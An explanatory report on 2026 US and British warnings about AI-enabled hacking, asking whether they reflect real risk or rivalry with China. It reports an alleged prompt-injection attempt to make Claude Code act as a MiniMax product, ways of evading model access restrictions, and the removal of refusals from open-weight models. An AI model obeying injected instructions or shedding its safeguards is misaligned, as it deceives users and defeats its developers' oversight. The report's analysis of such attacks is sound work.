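# Government warnings about AI-enabled cyber attacks: real risk or rivalry between the United States and China?

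## What are these warnings, and why are they doubted?

On 3 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps the country defend its computer networks, forecast that China and Russia would routinely use artificial intelligence in their hacking by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). China's foreign ministry replied the next day that Britain had no evidence and was reviving hacking allegations as a pretext to curb China's AI development, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026, *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK*).

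Security agencies issued several public warnings about AI and hacking in 2026. The broadest came on 22 June from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The leaders of six agencies told company boards that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks, and that the most capable models would transform attack and defence within months. They did not accuse any country, but other warnings, including the NCSC's, name China. China's Ministry of State Security has in turn warned about American models.

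People doubt these warnings mainly because outsiders cannot see some of the evidence and because the agencies that hold it serve states that compete in AI and spy on one another.

### Who issues the warnings

Five of the six agencies that signed the June statement belong to signals intelligence organisations, which collect intelligence by intercepting electronic communications. The sixth, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is outside the intelligence services and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure.

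The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Department of War, is one of them. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* lists foreign signals intelligence and cyber security together, and adds that the agency "enables computer network operations", which covers breaking into and disrupting other people's networks as well as defending one's own. The NSA says that even its cyber security arm offers combined defensive and offensive operations.

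In Britain the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The NCSC's job is defence, but GCHQ also supplies staff to the National Cyber Force, alongside the Ministry of Defence and the foreign intelligence service. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes cyber operations "on a daily basis", including covert ones that make an adversary's technology work badly or stop working. Some operations directly support the NCSC by undermining the methods of particular hacking groups. The force generally does not acknowledge its operations, so anyone who counted state hacking from British public statements would find a good deal by China and Russia and very little by Britain.

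The smaller partners follow a similar pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate includes offensive cyber operations among its functions, and Justice Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) gives the Canadian signals agency a mandate for "active cyber operations". New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) says it does signals intelligence work and provides cyber security to organisations of national significance.

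China's Ministry of State Security, which warns Chinese users about American AI, is the country's main civilian intelligence service. It spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. Most of the Western warnings also come from intelligence services. In July 2021 the US government said that hackers affiliated with the Chinese ministry had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world, which Beijing denied.

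Because of this double role, the agencies' staff, who break into foreign networks or work alongside people who do, are well placed to know what AI adds to an intruder's abilities. They also have methods to protect and an interest in how the public sees their rivals. The NCSC's analysts say that their assessment of the threat up to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Readers can check the academic work and open sources, and perhaps some of the industry knowledge, but not the classified intelligence. In the June statement, by contrast, the agencies gave a timetable of months without explaining its basis. The trade news site CyberScoop noted that they did not specifically cite secret or classified sources for their conclusion.

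### How an attack proceeds

A hospital's staff might log in from home through a remote-access server. An attacker would first look for a way in, which could be a stolen password, an employee who opens a fraudulent email, or a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit. For example, the server's login page might have a flaw that lets the attacker run commands on the server by sending it a malformed request.

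An attacker who knows about the flaw still needs an exploit, meaning code that reliably triggers the flaw on the hospital's version of the software. Using that code in an attack is called exploitation. The difference between discovery and exploitation matters a great deal in judging the warnings, because software makers announce many of the flaws they repair, while a break-in may go unnoticed for months.

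An attacker who has broken into one server usually wants something else on the network. The attacker searches for saved passwords and carelessly configured accounts, gains an administrator's powers, and moves from machine to machine towards the patient records or the backups. What happens next depends on the attacker's purpose. A spy quietly copies data out, a criminal gang uses ransomware to encrypt it and demands payment, and a saboteur shuts systems down or keeps the access in reserve for a crisis.

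The software's maker can close the hole with a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. If the maker does not yet know of the flaw, or has not fixed it, the flaw is a zero-day, and the hospital has no patch to install. But a patch helps only those who install it, and publishing one also gives attackers a clue: by comparing the old version of the program with the new, they can work out what was wrong and attack everyone who has not updated. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. (Microsoft said that the exploit had been stolen from the NSA, which shows how an agency's offensive tools can end up hurting the people it defends.)

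Late patching is a problem even in espionage. According to Martin, the NCSC found that state-linked hackers often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws for which a patch already existed. This is why the Five Eyes cyber security agencies stress that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation is shrinking. Taking six weeks to install updates is tolerable if attackers need two months to write an exploit, but not if they need two days. The agencies singled out operational systems with long update cycles, which include much industrial equipment.

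### Where AI comes in

AI can shorten almost every step of the hospital attack. A model can search large amounts of code for flaws, or compare two versions of a program to see what a patch changed. It can draft an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again. It can write a convincing email in the victim's language. Inside the network, an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions without waiting for a person to direct each one, can read configuration files and test passwords. A model can then sort the stolen documents.

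The same abilities also help defenders, and the most visible effect so far is on finding and fixing flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, pointed in November to large technology companies that fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose maintainers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Yet experts had not observed a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin also reported. Those figures are good evidence that people are finding flaws faster, but much weaker evidence about attacks, because intruders cannot use a flaw once the software's maker has fixed it and people have installed the patch.

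British officials describe AI as a way to improve existing attack techniques, not as a new kind of weapon. In May 2025 the NCSC expected these improvements to raise the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027. In its latest annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency likewise says AI will probably increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which attackers pursue their goals, but leave the goals themselves unchanged. The question to test is therefore how much faster and cheaper familiar attacks will become, and for whom.

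Who can use AI for hacking depends partly on how companies release their models. When a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse and close a hacker's account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its maker can train it to refuse to help with hacking, but cannot stop users from removing those refusals through further training. In 2025, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, and most other groups to repurpose commercial or open models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many open-weight models, so concern about open models easily becomes, or sounds like, concern about China.

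A related dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that the newer model picks up some of the older one's abilities at a lower cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA (2026), together with CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, accused AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies published this as a cybersecurity advisory, although distillation need not involve breaking into anything, because a company can collect the outputs by asking the model a very large number of questions. In this case, it is hard to separate protecting networks from protecting an American commercial lead.

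Attribution is a public judgement about who carried out an attack. Investigators compare the intruder's code, servers, targets and working habits with those of earlier cases, and governments may add intercepted communications that they will not publish. With AI, investigators must also establish whether a person or a model wrote the exploit, and the traces on the victim's machines may not reveal this even when they know who broke in. The company that runs the model may have better evidence in its records of what the user asked for, but no company has such records if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

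### The rivalry behind the dispute

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI models, and it has changed the rules several times. American officials justify the controls by pointing to AI's military uses. The Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development, and it views warnings about Chinese AI the same way.

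The competition extends to the models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic said that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that in June the company temporarily suspended access to two of its newest models after a US government directive barred all foreign nationals from using them. The directive applied to Britons and Australians as much as to Chinese users, so rivalry with China alone does not explain it. But it showed that, in the same month as the Five Eyes statement, Washington wanted to keep a model's hacking ability in American hands.

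Accusations of hacking predate these warnings. In February 2024 the NCSC (2024) joined an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to the Chinese state and that had compromised US critical infrastructure. Later that year American authorities reported that hackers tied to the Chinese state had got into US telecommunications networks, as Horne (2024) recalled in a speech. Britain sanctioned two China-based companies in December 2025 over alleged cyber attacks, and a Chinese spokesperson condemned "political manipulation under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to Guo and Li (2026) in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Beijing's November reply thus made an established complaint about a new subject.

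China makes accusations too. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Centre, which keeps the country's standard time. Guo and Li also cite a *Financial Times* report of June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for offensive operations, with engineers working inside the agency. It was unclear whether those engineers assisted in live operations.

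### Several questions in one

The two governments were partly talking about different things in the November exchange, though they seemed to contradict each other. Mao Ning, the Chinese spokesperson, called AI's cyber risks a global challenge that needs new rules under the United Nations, as Xinhua reported. She objected to Britain's motives and its evidence against China. Proof that AI-enabled attacks are increasing would not answer her objection, and the hospital's server would be no safer if it were proven that Britain wants to slow China's AI industry.

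"Real risk or rivalry?" runs together at least five questions:

- Is the danger real? This concerns what AI systems can do and what attackers have done with them. The answer would be the same if no agency had ever issued a warning.
- Does the agency believe what it says? A sincere warning is one whose issuer believes it, and it can still be wrong. An accurate warning matches the actual risk, whatever the issuer's motive.
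- Is the danger overstated? Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more urgent than the evidence supports. An agency could be right that AI helps attackers and still inflate the threat by saying "months" where its evidence supports "years".
- Is China singled out fairly? That takes a comparison with other attackers. Horne spoke of Russian and Iranian operations in the same November speech, but called China the state "best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). A fair comparison would also have to include what Western agencies do to China.
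- Who gains? Strategic positioning means issuing, timing or wording a warning to win an advantage over a rival state. Agencies may also want larger budgets, and AI companies may like to hear officials call their products formidable. China's security ministry has interests of its own when it tells people to be wary of American models.

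## What do the American and British warnings say, and which of them name China?

Four documents from 2026 set out the main American and British warnings, and two of them name China. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. In November, the NCSC said that the Chinese state was better placed than any other to use AI against Britain's infrastructure. The Five Eyes statement of June and an American warning about encryption in December refer to "adversaries" without naming them.

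### June: a timetable for company boards

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a warning of fewer than a thousand words in June. Martin was still quoting one sentence from it in November: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The agencies do not make clear what they expect to happen within months. In the sentence before, they write that frontier models, the most capable at a given time, "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and will transform attack and defence. They do not say who anticipates this. It could be the AI companies, the agencies' own testers or intelligence analysts. Near the end they repeat the timetable in a weaker form, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". A board that accepts the weaker version could just review its plans every quarter, but the stronger one is a reason to spend money at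 once. The agencies give no probability for either version and set no threshold, such as a number of attacks or a task that a model must complete, so nobody could say by a particular date that the forecast had failed.

The agencies' claims about the present are easier to check. They write that AI already makes it easier for unskilled attackers to get started and that adversaries are already using it to move faster. They cite no incident, hacking group, model or figure to support this, though a short notice for executives would not normally include technical evidence.

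Six officials signed the statement: Stephanie Crowe of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Rajiv Gupta of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Catriona Robinson of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, Horne for Britain, David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA. Their signatures show that five governments agreed on a text. They are weaker evidence that the six agencies reached the same judgement separately. The signatories note that they share information about threats, so one agency's finding can shape what the other five believe.

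The agencies ask company leaders for five practical things, which are easiest to picture at the hospital with the remote-access server:

1. Expose less. The hospital should ask whether the server needs to face the internet at all, and isolate systems that do not.
2. Patch faster, and decide which updates matter most, because AI gives attackers a working exploit sooner.
3. Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support. A scanner running on an abandoned version of Windows will never get another patch.
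4. Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
5. Rehearse for a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen, and practise containing it and recovering.

The agencies admit that "these actions are not new", though they call them newly urgent. All five would help against a Russian spy or a teenage criminal as much as against a Chinese intelligence officer, and would be worth doing even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The agencies also tell companies to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws in their software and spot unusual behaviour on their networks. They want software makers to build products that are secure from the start.

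### September: copying models

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that this copying is the core of how they develop AI.

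A company that distils a model learns more if it gets the chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before it answers, as well as the answers. The agencies say that the Chinese companies try to obtain this working. American AI companies restrict access from China, so the requests travel through cloud providers, resellers whose systems hide who the user is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If an American company blocks one route, software switches the traffic to another. The distillers also check the quality of the answers, in case the American company has noticed them and started sending worse ones. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, also lists fraudulent account creation as a method.

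Very little of this is hacking like the attack on the hospital. In their executive summary, the agencies accuse the companies of breaking terms of use and dodging geographic restrictions, but they accuse nobody of breaking into a network, stealing a model's trained parameters or using a distilled model in a cyber attack. The nearest thing to an attack technique in the charges against individual companies is the allegation that MiniMax used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that a model reads. MiniMax allegedly did this to try to make Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, behave as if it were a MiniMax product.

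Most of the skills that the companies allegedly copied also have little to do with hacking. DeepSeek's list includes legal work, answering questions and creative writing. Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax also sought software engineering, which is relevant because a model that is good at writing and repairing code will tend to be better at finding flaws in it. Distillation could also be a security concern because it helps Chinese companies catch up, and several of them publish open-weight models, which a criminal can download and strip of their refusals. But the harm that the NSA, CISA and FBI name in their summary is that the copying is "threatening U.S. technological leadership".

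The agencies are much more specific here than in June. They say which companies queried which models, when and for what purpose. For instance, they say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. But the agencies do not include the account records or network traffic behind these conclusions in the advisory's section on attribution. The American AI companies whose computers answered the queries could confirm or dispute much of this, but they are not neutral, because they are the injured party.

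Some of the details do not fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of that September. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 during the year, so the agencies may well be right about the copying but wrong about the dates. Their list for Moonshot also includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which is odd because it is an open-weight model that people can run on their own computers without a grey-market proxy.

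The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Stan calls this the advisory's sharpest line, since the figure had persuaded markets that a frontier model could be built for that little. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the sum covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The objection is fair, but it is unusual for agencies to use a cybersecurity advisory to correct a competitor's reputation for low costs.

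The document names China. In it, the three agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying, but of the Chinese state they say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, paid for it or received the results. If the agencies used "likely" as the American intelligence community's analytic standards define it, they put the chance that the government knew at between 55 and 80 per cent.

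The agencies advise American AI companies to take three measures, none of which would help the hospital. The companies should watch for suspicious accounts, such as a new subscription that runs at maximum usage from its first hour. They should subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful, though this would also harm any honest heavy user mistaken for a distiller. And they should share information with cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread over many routes may look harmless on each one.

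### November: Britain's forecasts to 2028

The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, along with a separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Unlike the June statement, the British forecasts include probabilities. British intelligence analysts express these in the fixed terms of the "probability yardstick". The yardstick comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for analysts across government. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that it uses the yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction". Each term, such as "likely", stands for a range of percentages, so ministers can tell roughly what probability the analyst meant. The ranges below are approximate, and the yardstick deliberately leaves gaps between them.

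| Term | Probability | Judgements by the NCSC in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will act as a force multiplier, letting the same people do more |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028; China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028; China intends to use AI against British infrastructure; AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks |
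| Likely, or probably | 55–75% | – |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | – |

The NCSC says that AI is "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between a quarter and a third, which is higher than readers may assume from ordinary English.

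News reports often lost these distinctions. The NCSC rated the ransomware attack "highly likely", as Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review*. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, described such attacks on Britain as "likely", and Guo and Li, drawing on *The Guardian*, wrote "probably". The three terms are close in everyday speech, but on the yardstick "likely" and "probably" mean odds of about two to one, while "highly likely" means nearly six to one. The headline of the NCSC's own press notice, *Cyber chief*, made the attacks sound certain by giving no probability and describing the country as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

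The NCSC's 2028 forecast about ransomware is easily confused with an older one, which covers any kind of attack on old, unpatched systems. In June, Horne spoke about attackers using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of his remarks from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, reports that the NCSC thought this "likely". EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government told Parliament in July that it was "highly likely". Either the NCSC raised its estimate within weeks or somebody paraphrased loosely.

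The forecast puts the chance of AI-powered ransomware hitting critical infrastructure by 2028 at 80 to 90 per cent, but how alarming that is depends on what would count. One attack would be enough. British officials define critical national infrastructure to include health, food, transport and finance as well as energy and defence, so a gang that encrypted one hospital's records could fulfil the forecast. "AI-powered malware" might mean a malicious program that uses a model while it runs, or one that a criminal wrote with a model's help. If the second counts, the forecast would be very likely to come true but hard to confirm from the traces on a victim's machine. "By 2028" is also ambiguous, because in November 2026 the start of that year was fourteen months away and the end was twenty-six. EconoTimes took the phrase to mean "before 2028", while the NCSC's own "within two years" points to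 late 2028.

In his most dramatic sentence, Horne told his audience that Britain faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" sounds like the yardstick's "realistic possibility", which would make the rise slightly less likely than not, but it is not a yardstick term and he gave no figure. No other claim the NCSC made that day was about so near a date, and none was less precise about probability.

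### What the NCSC says about China

Two of the British judgements concern China directly. In one, the NCSC forecasts that China, Russia and other hostile states will "routinely" use AI for their geopolitical goals by 2028.

The other judgement is specific to China. The Straits Times quotes Horne as saying that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against Britain's infrastructure and other strategic targets. He qualified the claim about China's intent with "highly likely" but stated its ability as fact. The newspaper's opening paragraph instead qualified the ability, saying that China was "likely the best equipped". Horne did not say that China would attack. China would still have to decide to act, and "operations" can include quietly gaining access to a network and keeping it for a crisis.

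Outsiders can test the claim about China's ability more easily than the claim about its intentions, because researchers can measure Chinese models and compare China's known hacking groups with those of other countries. According to EconoTimes, Horne's June speech cited Volt Typhoon, the group that got into American infrastructure. That case is evidence that hackers linked to China seek access to such systems, but it is little evidence of whether they mean to use AI to do it. Beijing has denied the accusations.

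The NCSC calls China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to Britain, but Constantin reports that the review also names Russia as the most audacious threat today and describes Iran-linked groups causing indiscriminate disruption. The strongest recent example of a state attacking infrastructure is the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the European Union blamed on a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. It could have cut off 500,000 people if it had worked. The NCSC ranks China above Russia for infrastructure because of its capability with AI, though past conduct alone might have put Russia first.

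### The evidence behind the British forecasts

The NCSC publishes more figures than the signatories did in June. Between September 2025 and August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 (about 4% of reports) as nationally significant. It also cites a government research estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. Separately, Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from its 2025 attack.

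These numbers show that cyber attacks are common and expensive, but they do not measure how much AI contributed. The review also contains evidence that attackers do not yet need many new methods. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: an attacker exploited a public-facing application, sent a fraudulent email, misused a valid account or exploited a remote-access service. This fits the NCSC's view, as ABC News reported it, that AI improves existing techniques more than it creates new vulnerabilities. The British forecast is therefore that attackers will use the same four methods much more often.

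Some of the evidence comes from Project DROMOS, a trial in which officials used frontier AI systems to look for weaknesses in government networks. They planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to Martin. The trial directly tested whether AI can find flaws in real networks, but a person still has to confirm that an attacker could use each potential issue. It also shows only that a defender with full permission can find such flaws, whereas an attacker would have to work from outside and avoid being noticed.

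The NCSC also argues in its review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the network and can monitor it, change it and decide what normal behaviour looks like. It adds that they will keep this advantage only if they invest in it. The government announced new spending alongside the review. An agency that only wanted to frighten people would have little reason to say that defenders have the advantage.

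The NCSC asks British organisations, especially their senior managers, to keep devices up to date, limit administrators' access and back up important data, and it calls for urgent investment in resilience. Horne told executives that if they failed to act, they would have to explain why food was missing from the shelves and the lights were off. The advice in Britain's most China-specific warning does not mention China, and it overlaps heavily with what the Five Eyes agencies had asked for in June.

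### December: encryption and the unnamed discoveries

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the American president on cyber policy, issued a joint statement about cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. The three bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

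The officials did not publish the discoveries, so a reader cannot judge the warning. There is a respectable reason for withholding them, since security researchers often keep a flaw quiet until its owner can repair it, and the NSA said that the companies had disclosed their discoveries responsibly. The reassurance that the threat is not "immediate and widespread" also leaves open the possibility that it is immediate for a few systems or will be widespread in five years.

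At the same time, the NSA separately urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies the US government's most sensitive networks, both classified and military, to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Much of today's encryption, including the widely used RSA method, depends on calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum methods rely on other mathematical problems that should resist such a machine. The NSA says the switch is urgent because adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read once they can decrypt it. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years, for example, could be exposed if such a computer is built within ten years.

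Both this reasoning and the migration predate the AI discoveries. President Trump had signed an executive order in June that gave agencies until 2035 to finish the migration, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The NSA's guidance in December told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. The guidance does not say that those methods had failed, and none of them had been approved for national security systems. The NSA suggested a larger version of RSA, with a 3,072-bit key, as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade. It would be unlikely to do so if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at that size.

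Anthropic had added to the confusion a few days earlier by publishing research by one of its models on lattice cryptography, a family of methods based on the geometry of regular grids of points in many dimensions. The leading post-quantum standards, which the NSA wants everyone to adopt, belong to this family. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in certain lattices. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the joint statement referred to this work. They noted that the NSA spoke of several companies and left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

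*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. These positions are consistent because the case for migrating rests on quantum computers and stolen data, and would stand even if the AI discoveries came to nothing. The experts objected to the impression the warnings left. Geller himself summarised the government's message as saying that AI models were getting closer to cracking the encryption that "underpins all of modern life", which is much broader than "some cryptographic systems".

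Anthropic's announcement drew a sharper backlash. Critics pointed out that quantum computers were still years away from use outside research laboratories and that the lattice work left RSA unaffected. They were judging only the published research, so their criticism doesn't settle whether the unpublished discoveries are serious.

### The four warnings compared

Of the two documents that name China, one recommends that American AI companies protect their models from copying, and the other recommends that British organisations repair their networks.

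| Warning | Country named | Evidence shown | Action asked | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes statement, 22 June | None | None | Reduce exposure, patch faster, deal with old systems, control access, prepare for incidents | Boards and executives in all five countries; software makers |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, 8 September | China: six companies, "likely" with government awareness | Companies, models, periods and methods, but not the underlying records | Detect distillers, alter the answers they receive, share information | American AI companies |
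| NCSC annual review and assessment, 3 November | China, Russia and Iran; China "best positioned" to use AI against infrastructure | Incident figures, case studies and a government trial; the assessment also draws on classified intelligence | Update devices, limit administrators' access, back up data, invest in resilience | British organisations, especially senior managers |
| NSA, CISA and ONCD statement, with separate NSA guidance, 2 December | None; the NSA refers to "adversaries" | None; the discoveries remain unpublished | Speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography | For the NSA guidance, owners, operators and suppliers of classified and military networks |

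## What would show that a warning is sincere, exaggerated or strategic?

The agencies published no evidence with their June and December warnings, so readers had to decide how much to trust the agencies. Economists and political scientists have long studied situations in which a speaker wants something from a listener and knows more than the listener does.

### Sincerity, accuracy and motive

Whether a warning is sincere, whether it is accurate and why it was issued are separate questions. In the invented cases below, a warning counts as strategic only if its issuer wants an advantage over a rival state. Issuers can have other motives, but this is the one in dispute here.

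| Sincere? | Accurate? | Strategic? | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Analysts find criminals testing a flaw in hospital servers and tell the hospitals. The attacks begin a week later. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An agency finds a rival state's hackers inside a power company. It sits on the news for a month and publishes on the eve of a vote to ban the rival's equipment. |
| Yes | No | No | A tester accidentally leaves a password in an AI model's instructions, and the model logs in. The agency warns in good faith about a hacking ability that the model lacks. |
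| Yes | No | Yes | An agency falls for a rival's faked demonstration of an AI hacker and publicises it to win support for export controls. |
| No | Yes | No | An official thinks a flaw is trivial but signs a warning so that nobody can blame her later. Criminals use the flaw to shut down a port. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Officials think a rival is years away from using AI in attacks, but say "months" to get sanctions approved. The rival has already started. |
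| No | No | No | An agency's director predicts a wave of attacks that he does not expect, because ministers are about to review his budget. No wave comes. |
| No | No | Yes | An agency makes up a story about a back door in a rival's software so that allies will stop buying it. |

An exaggerated warning describes a real danger as larger or more imminent than it is. The issuer may not know that the warning is exaggerated.

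Sincerity is hard to establish even from inside an agency. Analysts may believe a careful judgement that the press office then states more strongly, as when the NCSC's press notice in November left out the probability. People also come to believe what suits them, which Thrall and Cramer call a motivated bias in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a 2009 collection about American warnings after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This bias helps to explain how leaders who look self-serving can sincerely think they are acting for the nation. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old server needs to know whether the warning is accurate, and the agency's sincerity matters only as evidence of that.

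### Why a motive weakens a warning without refuting it

A warning can be true even when the government issuing it benefits from being believed. Governments have made serious mistakes by forgetting this. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders dismissed the warning as bluster because they knew Russia had every reason to sound tougher than it was, but Russia mobilised within days.

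The Germans were right that a motive makes a warning less informative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose that a reader puts the chance of a serious risk at 30 per cent before hearing from the agency. The agency would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk were real. Because it also gains from alarm, it would warn with probability 0.6 if the risk were not real. After the warning, the chance that the risk is real is

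(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

In a thousand such situations, the risk would be real in 300, and the agency would warn in 270 of those. The risk would not be real in the other 700, but the agency would still warn in 420 of them. A reader would therefore hear a warning in 690 situations, of which 270 would be dangerous.

Suppose instead that the agency has little to gain from a false alarm and would warn with a probability of only 0.1 when the risk is not real. False alarms fall from 420 to 70, and the same warning raises the reader's belief that the risk is real from 30 to about 79 per cent.

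If an agency would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave a reader who had put the chance of danger at 30 per cent with the same estimate. A critic who proves that an agency would have raised the alarm regardless has therefore shown that its warning is no evidence either way. This does not make the risk lower than the reader first thought, and it does not affect evidence from other sources. The warning should lower the reader's estimate only if the agency was more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

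In practice, nobody knows whether 0.6 is right. A reader who trusts the NSA might put the figure at 0.1, and a Chinese diplomat might put it at 0.9. They could agree about everything else and still disagree about how much weight to give the warning.

### What a biased adviser can still convey

The calculation above treats a warning as a yes or a no. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows how large something is and can describe it in any words. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by saying the words and the listener cannot check them.

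In the simplest version, the danger, θ, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agency knows θ. After hearing the agency, the public chooses how much to spend on defence, *a*. The public wants spending to match the danger, so its loss is (*a* − θ)². The agency wants spending to be 0.1 higher than that, so its loss is (*a* − θ − 0.1)². The public knows about this bias.

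Suppose the public believed any number the agency gave. If the danger were 0.5, the agency would say 0.6 to get the spending it wanted. Once the public learned to subtract 0.1, the agency would say 0.7. The public would then subtract 0.2, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

Vaguer language survives. Let the agency say only "low" or "high", and switch from one to the other when the danger reaches some level *t*. On hearing "low", the public knows that the danger is between 0 and *t* and spends the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing "high", it spends (1 + *t*)/2. The agency has no reason to cheat if, at exactly *t*, it does not mind which word it uses. That happens when the spending it would like, *t* + 0.1, is halfway between the two amounts:

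*t* + 0.1 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = (1 + 2*t*)/4, so *t* = 0.3.

"Low" therefore leads to spending of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65. If the danger is 0.25, the agency wants spending of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the agency says "low" even though it is biased towards alarm. If the danger is 0.35, it wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high".

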